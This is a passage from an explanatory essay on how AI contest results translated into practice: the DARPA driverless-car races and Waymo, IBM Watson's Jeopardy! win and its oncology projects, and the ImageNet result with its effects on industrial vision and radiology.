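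The lasers could reliably detect obstacles about 22 metres ahead, which was far enough for driving at about 25 miles an hour. To go faster, Stanley used a camera. The software learned the colours of the ground that the lasers had just found to be flat, then looked for similar colours further ahead in the image. Stanley could speed up if the road looked clear, and otherwise slowed down until the lasers could check the ground. Because the software kept relearning the colours, it could cope when the light or the road surface changed.

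The Urban Challenge of November 2007 added traffic. On a closed air base in California, vehicles had to cover about 60 miles in under six hours, obey traffic rules, choose their own routes and deal with other cars, some of them driven by people. Six vehicles finished, with Carnegie Mellon's Boss first and Stanford's Junior second.

### From the contests to Waymo

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, with Thrun in charge. It recruited Chris Urmson, who had led the technical work on Boss, and several people from Stanford's team. *The Stanford Entry in the Urban Challenge* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008) lists Thrun, Michael Montemerlo, Anthony Levandowski and Dmitri Dolgov among its authors, and all four worked on Google's project. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016, and Dolgov later became its co-chief executive.

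The hardware carried over too. David Hall, an engineer who had entered the desert races, developed a spinning sensor with 64 lasers that could measure distances in every direction. Boss and Junior carried it in 2007, and Google's first cars used it too. The shared staff and sensor make the case for technique reuse much stronger here than in IBM's account of what Deep Blue led to.

After his victory, Thrun called the car a step towards a technology that "one day, might fundamentally change our lives" (*A Personal Account of the Development of Stanley*, 2006). Others gave dates in their forecasts, including General Motors, which had sponsored Boss and made its forecast two months after the Urban Challenge.

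| Forecast | Due | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 2008: driverless cars on the road | About 2018 | Waymo began charging for rides near Phoenix, usually with an employee at the wheel |
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people can use driverless cars | 2017 | Waymo gave selected Phoenix residents free rides, with an employee at the wheel |
| Ford, 2016: a ride service using cars with no steering wheel | 2021 | Ford had no such service, and its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
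| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016: driverless cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | People still drove almost all Lyft cars |

Waymo opened a driverless service to the paying public in Phoenix in 2020, thirteen years after the Urban Challenge. General Motors's forecast was off by only about two years, although it was wrong about which company would succeed. The two forecasts from 2016 were less accurate despite eight more years of evidence. Zimmer's was also much more ambitious, since it required driverless cars not just to exist but to take over most of a national business.

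Waymo reached San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. By October 2026 it was operating in 15 US cities, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), though CNN's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13 operating areas. It provided 15 million rides in 2025 and more than half a million a week by November 2026, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). Most of these weekly rides were in California, where state data analysed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show about 357,000 rides a week in September.

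Waymo's driverless cars have had real-world impact, but the business is not yet profitable. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other ventures lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. In California, Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles that quarter without a passenger.

### What a completed course left undone

A car can complete a 60-mile course without meeting most of the situations that make driving difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that one such situation comes up once every 100,000 miles. A single car on the Urban Challenge course would have had about a 0.06% chance of meeting it. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have met it more than 300 times.

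Even ordinary difficulties can be too rare for a course to reveal. Waymo's remote staff helped its California cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles that quarter, or about once every 200 miles, though the cars were not necessarily in danger. A car that needed help that often would have a good chance of finishing either DARPA course without help, but it would still need a support team to run as a taxi.

Roadworks became a serious problem for Waymo once its cars were using freeways. In May 2026 some of them drove into active construction zones. Waymo made corrections, but in November three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to get past police who were slowing traffic. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company could show that it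 had fixed the problem. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. The company said the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). But cars that share software can all make the same mistake, so a rare fault in one is a reason to restrict the whole fleet.

The contests also had fewer kinds of road users than public streets. In 2005 the vehicles did not have to drive in ordinary traffic, and in 2007 there were trained drivers but no pedestrians or cyclists. On public streets, pedestrians and cyclists get into situations that nobody would put in a contest. In 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, then dragged the injured person along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors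 stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work the following year.

The remaining task was to prove that the cars were safe. In the United States, about 1.2 people die on the roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, a driverless fleet would average three deaths in 250 million miles, and its chance of having none would be e^(−3), or about 5%. So even a company with no deaths would need to drive about 250 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars were safer than average. Researchers therefore also study injuries and less serious crashes, which happen often enough to compare sooner.

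Those comparisons are difficult too, because people leave about half of all crashes unreported, while robotaxi companies have had to report even minor scrapes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US insurers fund, tried to correct for this in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed 736 crashes from several companies and kept only the 22% that a person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. The gap was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies do not publish their mileage.

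Waymo's own comparison, which covers more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, shows 82% fewer crashes with injuries, close to the institute's figure of 81%. The benefit may be smallest in rear-end crashes. In an earlier breakdown by Waymo, its cars had only 44% fewer of these with injuries, compared with 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. One likely reason is that careful driving can do little to stop an inattentive driver behind from hitting the car.

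### Why the races still picked out a useful technology

The DARPA contests tested part of the real job of driving, though they left out a lot. Each vehicle had to sense its surroundings, decide where to go and drive itself there. In 2005 the teams received the route two hours before the start, so they could not build a vehicle that worked only on one known road. Netflix's contest also used real data from the job, but the company could change the job by changing its product, while driverless cars in 2026 still had to find the road and avoid hitting things.

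Several independent teams finished the driverless-car contests, with five vehicles finishing in 2005 and six in 2007, so the result was unlikely to depend on one team's trick or on luck. In this respect the contests differed from the single-system milestones that Volz and Naujoks warned about.

The two contests had very different lags because a bad film recommendation wastes a member's evening, while a bad driving decision can kill someone. Netflix could add two algorithms to a service it already ran and replace them if they worked poorly. Google had to pay for years of testing before it had a service to sell, and a company with less money might have given up. Observers in 2007 could see that the cars worked on the course, but they could not know that anyone would fund the testing for so long.

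Some of the technology predated the races. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon minivan steered itself for about 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while its researchers worked the throttle and brakes. DARPA gave rival teams a reason to build complete vehicles at the same time, and Google hired from the two best teams within about two years of the last race.

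## Watson's win on Jeopardy! and IBM's attempt to use it in medicine

After Deep Blue, IBM wanted another public challenge that would attract as much attention but be more relevant to its business. According to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, the researcher David Ferrucci proposed *Jeopardy!* in 2006. This American television quiz has clues on almost any subject, often phrased as puns or riddles. IBM chose it partly because it resembled work that customers would pay for. Companies keep much of their knowledge in ordinary documents, so a computer that could answer questions from text might be useful in customer service or health care.

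### What the quiz demanded

On *Jeopardy!*, three contestants compete to buzz in first after the host reads a clue. A correct response earns the clue's value and a wrong one loses it, so players need to judge whether they know the answer before they buzz. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) estimated that a champion-level computer would have to answer about 70% of clues, get more than 80% of those right, and take no more than three seconds over each. Watson could not use the internet during play. IBM and the show's producers left out clues that relied on pictures or sound, and those the host had to explain.

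IBM's existing question-answering program was nowhere near this standard. It ranked among the best in a contest at TREC, an annual conference on text search, but it got only 13% of a sample of *Jeopardy!* clues right.

Knowing when not to answer matters almost as much as knowing the answers. A system that knows the answers to 40 out of 100 clues will be right 40% of the time if it responds to all 100. If it can tell perfectly which ones it knows, it can respond to just 50 clues, including those 40, and be right 80% of the time. Past winners had typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues in a game and got 85% to 95% of those right.

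### How DeepQA answered a clue

The team called its design DeepQA. One of the clues it used as an example was "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974."

DeepQA first analyzed the question. It parsed the sentence and looked for the word that stood for the answer, here "He", which suggested a man. It also picked out the relation in the clue, which was that someone had pardoned this man on a given date.

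Next, the program ran several search engines over a stored collection of encyclopaedias, news articles, books and other texts, and extracted several hundred candidate answers from the results. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. If it was missing, no later step could recover it. A quick filter then reduced the list to about 100.

DeepQA gathered evidence by searching again with each candidate added to the words of the clue. One passage it found was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs then rated how well such evidence supported each candidate. One counted the important words shared by the clue and the passage, and another looked for similar sequences of words. Both gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. A third compared the grammatical structure and gave Nixon a higher score, because the clue was about the person who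 received the pardon. Other scorers checked facts such as dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, they ruled out Thoreau, born in 1817, which left Cervantes.

Finally, DeepQA turned the scores into a confidence, its estimate of the chance that an answer was right. The team ran the system on old clues with known answers, and a learning program worked out how much weight each scorer deserved. Here is a simplified version with three scorers and invented numbers:

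z = words + sequence + 5 × structure − 4.2

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

| Candidate | Words | Sequence | Structure | z | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 | 88% |
| Ford | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2 | 12% |

Watson buzzed in if its confidence in its best answer passed a threshold, which depended partly on the state of the game. An early version needed two hours per clue on one processor. The team cut this to a few seconds by spreading the work over thousands of processors.

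In 2008, Ferrucci and colleagues also tested DeepQA on the TREC questions to see whether it could do anything besides Jeopardy!, and it got about 35% right. They then spent a few weeks adding parts from older TREC systems and retrained the final scoring on TREC questions. This raised the figure to over 60%, higher than either of the older systems had scored. It was the best evidence before the broadcast that the method would carry over to other work. But TREC questions, like Jeopardy! clues, had short factual answers that the researchers could check against a key.

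### The broadcast and the Toronto error

Watson played Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's two most successful champions, in January 2011, and the match aired a month later. Over two games Watson won $77,147, Jennings $24,000 and Rutter $21,600. Two games are too few to measure ability, as the team had warned in advance. The team's tests on more than 2,000 unseen clues were better evidence, and in those DeepQA had reached the level of past winners.

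Watson's most famous mistake came at the end of the first game. In the category "US Cities", the clue described a city with one airport named after a Second World War hero and another after a battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson responded "What is Toronto?????" According to Discover's *Jeopardy, Day 2*, Ferrucci said the program gave category titles little weight because they can be misleading.

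Stephen Baker, who wrote a book about Watson, put its confidence at 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago (quoted in Mind Matters, 2019), while eWeek gave a figure of about 30%. Watson would not have buzzed on an ordinary clue, but the last clue of a game requires an answer. It lost only the $947 it had bet. Because Watson could stay silent on other clues, viewers had not seen many similar gaps in its knowledge.

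### What people expected in medicine

Expectations for Watson in medicine varied widely. Popular Science's *IBM's Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (2011) described a reference tool that would help doctors keep up with new research, and predicted that diagnosis systems were probably a few years away. Neil Mehta, a physician at the Cleveland Clinic, watched the match and concluded that Watson, or something like it, would change medicine. According to a case summary from the business school INSEAD (2023), senior managers and the media claimed that Watson would soon diagnose better than the best doctors.

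In 2012, IBM began working with two leading cancer hospitals, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and MD Anderson in Houston. MD Anderson told patients in *The future of cancer treatment and research* (2013) that its doctors would soon use a Watson system called the Oncology Expert Advisor, first for leukaemia and eventually, it hoped, in all its clinics.

### The MD Anderson project

The Oncology Expert Advisor was meant to combine patients' records with medical literature and help doctors elsewhere match the care at MD Anderson. The hospital signed its contract with IBM in June 2012 and extended it 12 times. The project first covered one group of blood disorders, then added five types of leukaemia after eight months and lung cancer two years later.

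A University of Texas audit, which CIO described in 2017, found that the project had cost $62 million. Almost $40 million went to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC, nearly all of it without board approval. The hospital paid contractors whether or not they finished the original work. According to DOTmed, it also set fees just below the threshold for board approval and spent $11.59 million in donations it had not yet received.

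By September 2016 no doctor was using the system in ordinary care, and no other hospital had tried it. IBM had ended its support, and the system was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use", according to IBM's agreement with the university. MD Anderson had changed its electronic records software, and nobody had adapted the advisor to the new format.

The auditors examined contracts and purchasing and said they were not judging the science, so the audit can't show whether better management would have saved the project, though it does show that four years of work at a leading hospital had led to no direct use. IBM called the pilot a success and said that the hospital could probably have put it to use. An IBM executive told BioWorld that the system had reached almost 90% accuracy.

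Lynda Chin, who led the project, said that teaching a machine to read medical records was much harder than anyone had expected. The records were full of abbreviations, errors and personal shorthand. There were also too few patients to learn from. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients is a small sample once researchers divide them into groups that respond differently to treatment.

### Watson for Oncology

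The work with Sloan Kettering led to Watson for Oncology, a product that ranked treatments for a patient. The medical news site STAT investigated it in 2017, in an article that Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. More than 50 hospitals had agreements to use it, and IBM's Watson products cost them $200 to $1,000 per patient.

The cancer product's recommendations came from Sloan Kettering's doctors, who told the system how to treat patients with particular characteristics. The system searched the medical literature only for articles to support a recommendation and provide background. Even this product was therefore only a weak case of direct use of DeepQA, which had won the quiz by finding the answers in text.

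STAT found that doctors' experiences varied a lot. At a Florida hospital, Watson suggested a chemotherapy that the oncologists had already chosen, though one of them said the accompanying articles made him more confident. For a surgeon in South Korea, Watson sometimes recommended a drug normally used when breast cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, even though the patient's cancer had not spread there. It supported the recommendation with a study of patients whose cancer had spread. Other Korean researchers found that national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer.

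Most of the published research measured how often Watson agreed with doctors. It agreed about 33% of the time at a Danish hospital, which decided not to buy the system, and as much as 96% of the time for some cancers elsewhere. These studies were conference abstracts at the time, and all but one of the studies of Watson for Oncology involved a paying customer, IBM staff or both.

Even near-perfect agreement would not show that patients did better. If Watson and a hospital's doctors agree on 90 patients out of 100, Watson may save time on those 90, but it doesn't change their treatment. The agreement rate also doesn't show who was right about the other ten. A low rate is just as hard to interpret. The Danish doctors complained that Watson relied too heavily on American studies, so their 33% agreement rate partly measured the difference between two medical traditions.

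The most promising case was a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists. Its doctors followed Watson's advice nearly 100% of the time, so patients got recommendations based on expertise the hospital lacked. This may have helped the patients, but IBM had run no clinical trials to measure the benefit, and the high rate of agreement shows only that the doctors trusted Watson.

In 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" by Watson. Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) gave an example in which Watson suggested giving a severely bleeding patient a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) noted that no patients were harmed. The documents attributed the errors to Watson's training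 on a small number of hypothetical patients.

Sloan Kettering defended the use of invented cases, arguing that old records show how doctors used to treat cancer and that standards change quickly (Advisory Board, 2018). That is a fair objection to copying past treatment, but an invented patient can't show whether a treatment worked. IBM said the product now covered 13 cancers and had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals. These figures suggest substantial use but don't show how often the advice changed a decision.

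### The sale, and what IBM did sell

By 2018 more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson. The wider Watson Health business brought in nearly $1 billion but made no profit, according to MM+M. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell its data and analytics products to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed the business Merative. These included a database of insurance claims and a drug reference service that IBM had acquired in 2016 when it bought the company Truven for $2.6 billion. The buyer was paying at least partly for assets that owed nothing to *Jeopardy!*

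John Kelly of IBM told Fortune (2019) that Watson had made "tremendous progress" in health care, where IBM used it to help insurers design benefit plans and to match cancer patients to clinical trials. Outside medicine, IBM credits Watson with improving customer service, producing local weather forecasts and estimating water use from aerial photographs. It also says that about 70% of the world's financial institutions use Watson. But by then Watson was a brand covering many products. A program that analyses photographs can't have drawn much on one that answered written clues, so these sales are better evidence that the name was valuable than that IBM reused the techniques from Jeopardy!

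The win clearly prompted work within IBM, whose health division had 7,000 people by 2017. Hundreds of other companies began developing AI for health care after 2011, but many might have done so anyway, since American hospitals were moving to electronic records in the same years.

### Where medicine differed from the quiz

A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short answer, but a question about medical treatment may not. STAT's reporters watched Sloan Kettering's doctors train Watson on bladder cancer. The doctors had to enter a recommended treatment for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, even though they had little evidence to go on and the best choice could depend on what the patient wanted.

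The text Watson used on the show also stayed the same during play, whereas in medicine, one conference presentation changed the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer within a week. Watson's trainers needed months to teach it about a new cancer. When IBM tried to model the decisions of lung cancer specialists, articles and guidelines did not always contain the answers, so the engineers had to learn by watching doctors work, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*.

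The largest difference between Jeopardy! and medicine was how easily Watson's answers could be checked. Ferrucci's team had thousands of old clues with correct answers, so it could run more than 5,500 experiments in three years and keep the changes that improved Watson's score. The result of a cancer treatment can take years to appear, and doctors never learn how the same patient would have done on another drug. Watson's trainers used specialists' preferences instead of patient outcomes. These were quicker to collect but could not make the system better than the specialists.

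DeepQA had taken a few weeks to adapt to TREC, but Watson for Oncology took nearly six years to cover seven cancers. IBM's engineers were open about the difficulty of adapting the system. In 2015 Eric Brown described Watson as a set of technologies that IBM combined differently for each customer. His colleague Mike Barborak said that what was wrong with a patient, given hundreds of pages of records, "wasn't a good question for Watson to answer".

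In Language Log's *Ouch*, the linguist Mark Liberman concluded in 2019 that most of IBM's researchers had understood the technology's limits, while managers rushed to make money from the publicity. He based this on his own dealings with the company, including a conversation with a salesman who could not explain how Watson would improve Liberman's research on autism. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, told Black (2018), in *Healthcare AI Must Use Real-World Data to Avoid Generalization*, that a peer-reviewed journal would have published the evidence if Watson had already had a profound effect on medicine.

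## The ImageNet result of 2012, industrial computer vision and radiology

In 2012, while IBM was starting its hospital projects with Watson, three researchers at the University of Toronto won an academic contest in recognising objects in photographs. Google was using the winning method in a product within months, although the contest had no human champion and no television audience.

### The contest

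ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled photographs. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest using 1,000 of its categories. Contestants trained programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the programs then had to label new ones.

Each photograph had only one official label, even if it showed several things. If a photograph showed a strawberry and an apple, a program could not determine which of the two was the official label, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues explained in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The organisers therefore let programs name five categories for each photograph, and counted a mistake only if the official label was not among them. A program's top-5 error is the share of photographs it got wrong under this rule.

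| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (Toronto) | 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training photographs |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The last two figures come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts the error of a trained person at about 5%. The organisers retired this part of the contest after 2017.

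People usually compare AlexNet's error rate of 15.3% with the runner-up's 26.2%. This slightly overstates AlexNet's lead, because the 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which were also trained on other ImageNet photographs. A single network trained only on the contest's photographs had an error rate of 18.2%, eight points below the runner-up's. The winning error rate had fallen by only 2.4 points the year before.

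### How AlexNet worked

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described their system in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). Like TD-Gammon, the system was a neural network that learned by adjusting its weights, but it had 60 million of them.

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. A convolutional network slides small filters across this grid. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the results. For example, if a row of pixels has brightness 10, 10, 10, 90 and 90, and the filter has weights −1 and +1, the results are 0, 0, 80 and 0. The 80 marks the place where dark turns to light. Because the network uses the same filter at every position, it doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of a picture.

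Reusing filters also greatly reduces the number of weights. AlexNet's first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of about 35,000 weights. The layer turned 150,528 input numbers into 290,400 outputs, and would have needed about 44 billion weights if every output had its own weight for every input.

Four more convolutional layers applied filters to the results of earlier ones, so they could respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Three final layers combined these results into a probability for each category. Nobody designed the filters, which began as random numbers. After training, some of those in the first layer responded to edges at particular angles and others to patches of colour.

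Researchers had trained networks of this kind since the 1980s, but rarely on this scale. The Toronto team used two graphics processors, chips made for video games that carry out many simple calculations at once, and training took five to six days. The team also used two recent techniques. In the first, each unit added up its inputs and output the total, or zero if the total was negative. This made training several times faster than with the usual curved function. In the second, called dropout, the team switched off a random half of the units in two layers for each training example. This stopped units from relying too heavily on one another and made the network less likely to memorise its training photographs.

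### Who changed their minds, and how fast

Most vision researchers had believed that a good system needed features designed by hand. In a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Even after the contest, some researchers wondered whether the method would work on harder tasks, such as finding each object in a scene, and whether other groups could reproduce the result.

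Other researchers could test the Toronto team's method themselves because the team had published its code, which nobody outside IBM could have done with Deep Blue. In 2013, 24 teams entered the contest, more than in the previous three years combined, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. In 2014, nearly all of the 36 teams used them, and the best object-detection score almost doubled.

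Industry adopted deep networks just as quickly. In March 2013 Google bought a company that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had set up in 2012, according to the University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*. Google Research's *Improving Photo Search* (2013) reports that Google also built models similar to the winning ImageNet models and found that they had twice the average precision of the other approaches it had tried. Google bought the rights to the technology and launched it in photo search in a little over six months. By 2017 Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were also using deep networks for vision.

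This is one of the clearest cases of direct use after any AI contest. The lag was short partly because the test closely resembled the job. The organisers' stated goal was to work out what photographs showed so that people could search and label them, which is what Google's users wanted. Google, like Netflix, already ran the service, and a wrong result did little harm.

### Reusing the networks on other images

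The larger effect came from reusing the technique. A network that has learned to recognise a thousand kinds of object has also learned to detect edges, textures and shapes, which may be useful for other images. An engineer with only a few thousand pictures of diseased leaves can fine-tune such a network by replacing its last layer and continuing to train it on those pictures. A simpler option is to leave the network unchanged and train a small classifier on its outputs.

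*CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014) reused a network built for the 2013 ImageNet contest on several recognition tasks. The network competed well with specialised systems that researchers had tuned much more carefully. Convolutional networks also spread beyond photographs, and AlphaGo used them to process Go board positions.

Later gains on ImageNet carried over less reliably. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) compared 16 networks on 12 other image collections, and those that did better on ImageNet generally did better on the others. But as Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt pointed out in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), all 12 collections came from the web, like ImageNet itself. They tried 19 networks on six collections that specialists had assembled for practical purposes. Among networks that were at least 70% accurate on ImageNet, they estimated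 how much a gain of ten points there was worth elsewhere:

| Task | Gain for ten more points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in human cells | 2.9 points |
| Identifying animals in automatic wildlife photographs | 1.1 points |
| Detecting skin cancer | 0.5 points |
| Identifying diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 points |
| Grading eye disease caused by diabetes | 0.1 points |
| Classifying land in satellite images | 0.0 points |

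For eye disease, at least, the networks could have got more out of the images, so a limit in the images does not explain the result. The best networks that Fang and colleagues submitted scored 0.896 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with doctors, while the winner of a public competition had scored 0.936. Altering the colours and angles of the training images raised the score by about 0.03, more than switching to a newer network did.

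An earlier warning came from medical imaging, where it had become standard to start from a network trained on ImageNet. Raghu and colleagues examined this practice in *Transfusion* (2019). According to the summary of their results in *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021), starting from ImageNet weights did not significantly improve performance over starting from random weights, although it had other benefits. X-rays have little in common with everyday photographs. The general method of 2012 was therefore far more useful outside the contest than the last few points of ImageNet accuracy.

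### A new test for old networks

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning their networks to the same ImageNet test photographs for years, so the scores might have reflected familiarity with that test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the experiment that Koyejo cites. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period as the originals, and gave the people checking the labels nearly the same instructions.

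The scores fell but the ranking held. When only a network's first answer counted, the best dropped from 83% to 72%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44%. A simple formula predicted the new scores:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A network that scored 70% on the old test would score about 57.5% on the new one, and one that scored 80% would score about 68.6%. The gap between the two networks therefore grows from 10 points to about 11.1. If researchers had only been learning the quirks of the old test, the gap should have shrunk, because more of the later networks' scores would have come from those quirks.

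Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were slightly harder. They had asked several people whether each photograph showed, say, a strawberry, and recorded how many said yes. When they built a test from the photographs with the most agreement, the average score was 2 points higher than on the original test. When they matched the original test's level of agreement as closely as they could, the average score was 12 points lower, although the labels were correct in both versions.

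A program's rank on a fixed test is therefore more reliable than its score, but claims that a program is "superhuman" depend on the score. ResNet's top-5 error was about 1.5 points lower than the estimate for a trained person, while the choice of photographs alone could change top-5 accuracy by about 10 points. Different photographs might have changed people's scores too, although in a small check on a different image collection, Recht's team found that people did about equally well on old and new ones.

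### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Hinton made the best-known forecast to come out of this progress at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, and that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic also quotes his qualification that "it might be 10 years". The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that neither of the two prominent AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected. One of them was Richard Sutton, who developed the learning method that TD-Gammon used.

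Ten years have now passed, and the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before, and that 1,470 of the 7,469 job openings in May 2026 had been open for more than 60 days. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), gives a lower average of $520,000, up 48% from 2015, and reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

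Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that software would read images better, from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction did reasonably well on benchmarks. As early as 2017, the program CheXNet detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The advice also required that reading scans was most of the job, that hospitals could use the software without a doctor, and that demand for scans would not rise much. Hinton has since told the New York Times that he was speaking only about image analysis. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he still thinks the general direction was right and now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate.

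The forecast missed the shortage of radiologists and may have made it slightly worse. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

### Many approved tools, limited use

By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, about three-quarters of all cleared medical AI devices. A 2024 estimate was that 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* also puts the share at about half. But in a 2025 survey of organisations that had begun using or testing AI in radiology, only 19% reported a high degree of success.

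Part of the problem is that most of these models perform one task on one kind of scan, such as detecting lung nodules on a chest scan. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans that American radiologists read. Mousa found that a model's performance can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Mousa also found that, among models cleared in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Developers often train on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, which are the cases doctors already find easiest. One radiologist described a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

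Insurance rules would still limit the use of AI in radiology even if the software improved. The American public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". If Katz is right, today's employment figures partly reflect these rules and could change quickly if the rules did.

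A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that time, a hypothetical figure, each radiologist would need 18% less time for the same patients. But radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If all their work grew at that rate, the total would be 0.82 × 1.25, or about 102% of what it had been. AI could replace more of the work of radiologists who read scans from home all day, because they have fewer other duties.

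### Mammograms before deep learning

Hospitals had already widely adopted breast-screening software that did not help patients. In early trials, radiologists found more cancers when using programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). The FDA approved such software in 1998, and Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001. By 2010, radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms.

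The results in ordinary clinics were much worse. Researchers studied 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted the software. Those seven carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the computer's marks found barely half of the cancers in a set of mammograms, while others who read the same films without the marks found 68%. Many doctors seemed to treat an unmarked film as a healthy one. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

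The software's designers had tested whether it could help a radiologist in a study, but its benefit also depended on how doctors behaved once they were used to it. Judged by the number of installations, it would still have looked like a success in 2010.

### The Swedish trial

A large trial in Sweden has tested newer software under real screening conditions. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in The Lancet. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, AI decided whether a mammogram needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists look for signs of cancer.

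| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first difference was statistically significant, but the difference in cancers found between screenings was not. These are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, though the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, so AI narrowly met their standard.

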